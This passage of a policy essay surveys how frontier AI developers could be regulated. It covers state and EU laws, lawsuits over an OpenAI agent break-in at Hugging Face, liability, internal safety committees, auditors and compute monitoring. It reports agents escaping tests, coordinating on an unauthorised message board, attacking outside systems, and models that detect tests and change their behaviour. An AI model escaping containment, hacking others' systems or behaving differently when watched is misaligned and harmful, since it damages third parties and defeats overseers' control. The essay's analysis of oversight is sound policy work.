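SB 53 also did not cover the most serious incident of its first year, in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to the break-in. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. One probable reason for the gap is that a loss of control normally counts as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone.

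New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

The European Union's rules are stricter. Developers that sell a general-purpose model in Europe must assess and reduce its "systemic" risks if they trained it with more than 10^25 calculations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum fine would be about $1.3 billion at this year's rate of revenue. In the earlier example of a release with a 1% chance of catastrophe, a fine of this size, even if it were certain, would reduce the company's expected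 gain only from $5 billion to $3.7 billion. The Commission's power to order a model off the European market is probably a stronger deterrent, because such an order would stop the model's European revenue, as a shutdown stops a nuclear plant's.

### The contest over a federal law

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ban on state AI regulation, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Swenson writes in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that Trump has so far encouraged companies to police themselves but has shown some openness to more rules. Democrats, who want to regulate AI, won control of Congress in November.

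In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

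One argument for the requirement to go to court is that an official who could block models without a judge's approval might use that power to punish a company, as Judge Lin found the government had done to Anthropic. But the bill would require proof that may not exist. Suppose careful experts put the chance of catastrophe from a new model anywhere between 0.1% and 2%. The government could hardly prove that the danger was imminent, so the release would go ahead. If the developer instead had to show that the chance was below 0.3%, the point at which society breaks even in the earlier example, it would have to wait. A law could put this burden on the developer and still let it appeal to a court.

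California legislators introduced several stricter bills on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses two of them in *RTFB*. AB 1 would build on SB 53. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that developers use for AI research and development, set a minimum for spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models to develop their successors. The government could also limit how fast capabilities advance, and change that limit over time.

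SB 27 is one of the few proposals aimed directly at rivalry between developers, since a developer would lose less by slowing down if its competitors had to do the same. But a single state can't impose this on Chinese developers, and American companies might move some of their research elsewhere. Mowshowitz writes that he would not have supported such a bill a year ago because it might be implemented poorly. He now accepts that risk because he thinks AI may begin to improve itself in less than a year. If Congress overrides state laws, it could cancel both bills before anyone learns how well they work.

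### What courts and attorneys general can do

Attorneys general can sue AI developers under existing laws. On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over the July break-in under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

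The complaint names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as well as the company it controls, so nonprofit status did not protect the foundation from being sued. It also describes how little the attorney general could find out, even though he had separately negotiated regular access to OpenAI's senior managers. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

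Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. He also wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two defendants would owe only $400,000 in total. They could owe far more if it counted each misleading statement that reached a customer. California courts counted that way in a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, and the penalty was about $302 million. For safety, the court order would matter more than any penalty, because a judge could require better containment and punish OpenAI for ignoring the order.

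Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI responded to California's suit by saying it was being singled out for a problem every major developer has identified. This is partly true. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Anthropic found three intrusions by its own models when it checked its past tests, and that Meta made a similar disclosure. The three companies have very different structures, and none of those structures prevented such failures.

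Four nonprofits are asking a judge in San Francisco to stop five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on 12 November. According to Swenson, they argue that the companies violate the unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

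Private groups can use this law only if they have lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. California's highest court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the case may survive an early challenge. An order to halt development still seems unlikely, because judges rarely shut down an industry that legislators have chosen to allow. Such an order would end the race between the five companies but leave foreign competitors free to continue.

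Attorneys general have more power when they act together. According to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), a coalition of them wrote to Sam Altman in August that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws. That month Meta agreed to pay between $12 billion and $17.1 billion to settle claims by prosecutors from 47 states and other jurisdictions that it had deliberately made its social media addictive to children, as Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) reports. That is a large sum even for a very rich company. But Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, objects that fines and lawsuits come only after the harm, and wants rules that address the business model itself. Her objection is even stronger for a catastrophe that no settlement could reverse.

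### Making developers pay for more of the risk

In the early-release example, the release would stop being profitable only if the company had to bear $1.5 trillion of the $5 trillion in damage. Since it can pay at most $1 trillion itself, the law would have to make it insure at least another $500 billion. That is 25 times the maximum cover that Trout thinks one company can buy. Anthropic warns in its amended share prospectus, cited in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), that all insurers combined may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

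The government could provide the insurance instead and charge for it. A fair price for covering the $4 trillion that the company couldn't pay would be $40 billion, enough to stop the release. The $8 billion safety test that halves the risk would also cut the charge by $20 billion, so running it would be profitable, which it wouldn't be under strict liability alone.

Whether the charge works then depends on the government's estimate of the risk. If officials put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% when it was really 1%, they would charge $4 billion, and the company would still expect a net gain of $1 billion. Such errors are likely, because there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. Insurance and liability are therefore better suited to frequent, smaller harms, such as break-ins by escaped agents, than to the disasters that worry people most.

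Slabe proposes a new corporate crime for preventable harm caused by AI agents. A criminal fine has the same limit as damages, but a convicted company can also lose its reputation and government contracts. Prosecutors could also act after a small harm that might have been much worse.

A state project would escape most of the pressure that liability puts on a private company. People who lived downwind of the Nevada nuclear tests sued the US government and won at first. In 1987 an appeals court overturned the judgment, because the law protects the government from suits over many policy decisions. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, decades after most of the fallout. A law setting up a public AI project could commit the government in advance to compensating victims, but taxpayers would pay, so the officials in charge would still have less to lose than a company's owners.

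### Checks inside the company

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee. Its three members would all be independent directors and experts in AI safety, and they would oversee safety audits. The proposal is modelled on the audit committee that listed companies must already set up to oversee their accounts. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body for startup investors, could publish a list of candidates. This is a strange choice for a committee meant to resist investors, and a public body or scientific academy could keep the list instead.

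Independent experts are not enough on their own. A Stanford accounting professor chaired the audit committee of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding huge debts. Enron also paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, large consulting fees. Congress responded by banning auditors from doing most kinds of consulting for companies they audit and by creating a public board to inspect auditors. A safety committee would be similarly weak if all its information came from managers. OpenAI had a safety committee in July, but no committee could have acted on a break-in that the company hadn't noticed.

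Lévesque found that a company's structure alone doesn't hold it to its mission, so someone outside the company needs the power to enforce that mission. State legislators could let attorneys general enforce the public purpose of any large AI developer that is a public benefit corporation, as California's can already enforce OpenAI's commitments. Legislators would also have to replace the lenient balancing standard with a more specific duty. A company might respond by dropping its public purpose, so the law would work better if it covered every large developer.

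Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing information. After the July break-in, the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI's agents. According to Slabe, they found that around 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and around 700 had joined the attack. The public learned this because OpenAI had chosen to let outsiders examine its internal records. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that California lawmakers now want to station independent safety auditors inside the most advanced developers.

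American bank regulators have long kept examiners at the largest banks. The examiners see far more than they would in an annual inspection, but they can grow too close to the people they supervise. After the 2008 financial crisis, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to banks. AI auditors would be more independent if a regulator assigned them, moved them regularly between developers, and paid them from a fee on the whole industry. They would also need the right to report a danger to the regulator without the developer's permission.

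Employees often know about a danger before any auditor does. Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group it protects. The final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and leaves out contractors. An engineer on another team who discovered a hidden incident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not cover a danger that breaks no law.

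Companies can also use shares to keep staff quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and threatened that, if they refused, it would take back shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists reported it. Staff at a secret government project would face a different obstacle, since they can legally take classified concerns only to officials with clearance, such as inspectors general and certain members of Congress.

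### Permission to cooperate on safety

None of these internal checks removes a developer's fear of falling behind. Felstead lists several ways rivals could reduce it together, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents to one another, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and several large developers have agreed to share information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum.

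Joint safety tests leave companies free to compete on price and quality, so they carry less legal risk than a joint pause. In 2024, the US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Felstead suggests clearer official guidance and new laws modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing. Under the current law on joint research, for example, companies that notify the government in advance face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if a court finds a violation.

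An antitrust exemption that let developers agree to slow down could also help the largest ones keep prices high or shut out new competitors. A regulator could reduce this risk by approving each agreement in advance, publishing its terms and giving it an end date. Even then, the exemption would allow companies to slow down together without requiring them to, so the least cautious developer could refuse to join. The others might then decide not to slow down either, for fear of falling behind.

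### Will the companies capture their regulators?

Rules can't restrain developers if the developers write them. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied against it. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that many AI companies opposed.

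The industry also spends heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safety rules. The two groups disagree about regulation, but both give people who profit from AI more influence over who regulates it. Anthropic takes in about $125 million each day, so developers could easily spend far more.

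A developer's legal form seems to offer little protection against self-interested lobbying. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute dismissed an essay on AI policy by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer as a private company's attempt to promote policies "for its own benefit". OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general probably doesn't cover lobbying.

But industry influence has limits. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to toughen the law it had once opposed. OpenAI may have wanted to repair its reputation, or to shape amendments it could no longer prevent. Either way, a single public failure changed what the company was willing to support. Incident reports can therefore weaken the industry's influence over legislators, provided that developers can't choose which incidents to report.

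Several enforcers are also harder to capture than one. If the federal government is too friendly with developers, state attorneys general can still sue them and the European Commission can still fine them. This is a good reason to worry about a federal law that overrides state laws. It would spare companies from following different rules in each state, but it would also leave lobbyists with fewer officials to win over.

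### Can regulators act without the companies' knowledge?

Some contact with the industry is unavoidable, because developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models. A regulator that refused to hire or listen to them might ban harmless research and miss real dangers. Even a regulator who saw every file might misjudge recent models. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that these models can detect a test and change their behaviour.

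Rost compares six arrangements for overseeing AI, including the EU's rules, American regulation of medical devices and developers' voluntary commitments. In his own ratings, which he offers only as hypotheses, the power to correct or halt a system is more robust than the public's ability to understand and challenge decisions. This suggests that a regulator with limited knowledge should concentrate on powers it can use without fully understanding a model.

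The US Food and Drug Administration works partly in this way. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers must supply evidence that a device is safe and effective, and the agency can recall any that prove dangerous. It can reject weak evidence without knowing more about a device than the manufacturer does. A frontier model is much harder to test than a device that reads X-rays, so developers might often be unable to supply convincing evidence. They would then have to wait under this approach, but could go ahead under Anthropic's bill.

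Belfield proposes a similar system for AI, introduced in stages. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a risk assessment before each one, and eventually need approval to train or release the most dangerous models. Regulators would also monitor the largest data centres. One way to do this is to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip responds late, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The inspector would learn whether the chip was in use, but nothing about the model.

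Computing power is easier to measure than danger, and regulators can count chips without relying on a developer's account of its own model. They could inspect a company, a nonprofit or a government laboratory in the same way. But if developers learned to train dangerous models with far less computing power, as Belfield acknowledges they might, some of those models would fall below any fixed threshold. Regulators would then need evaluators inside the developers to tell them when to lower the threshold.
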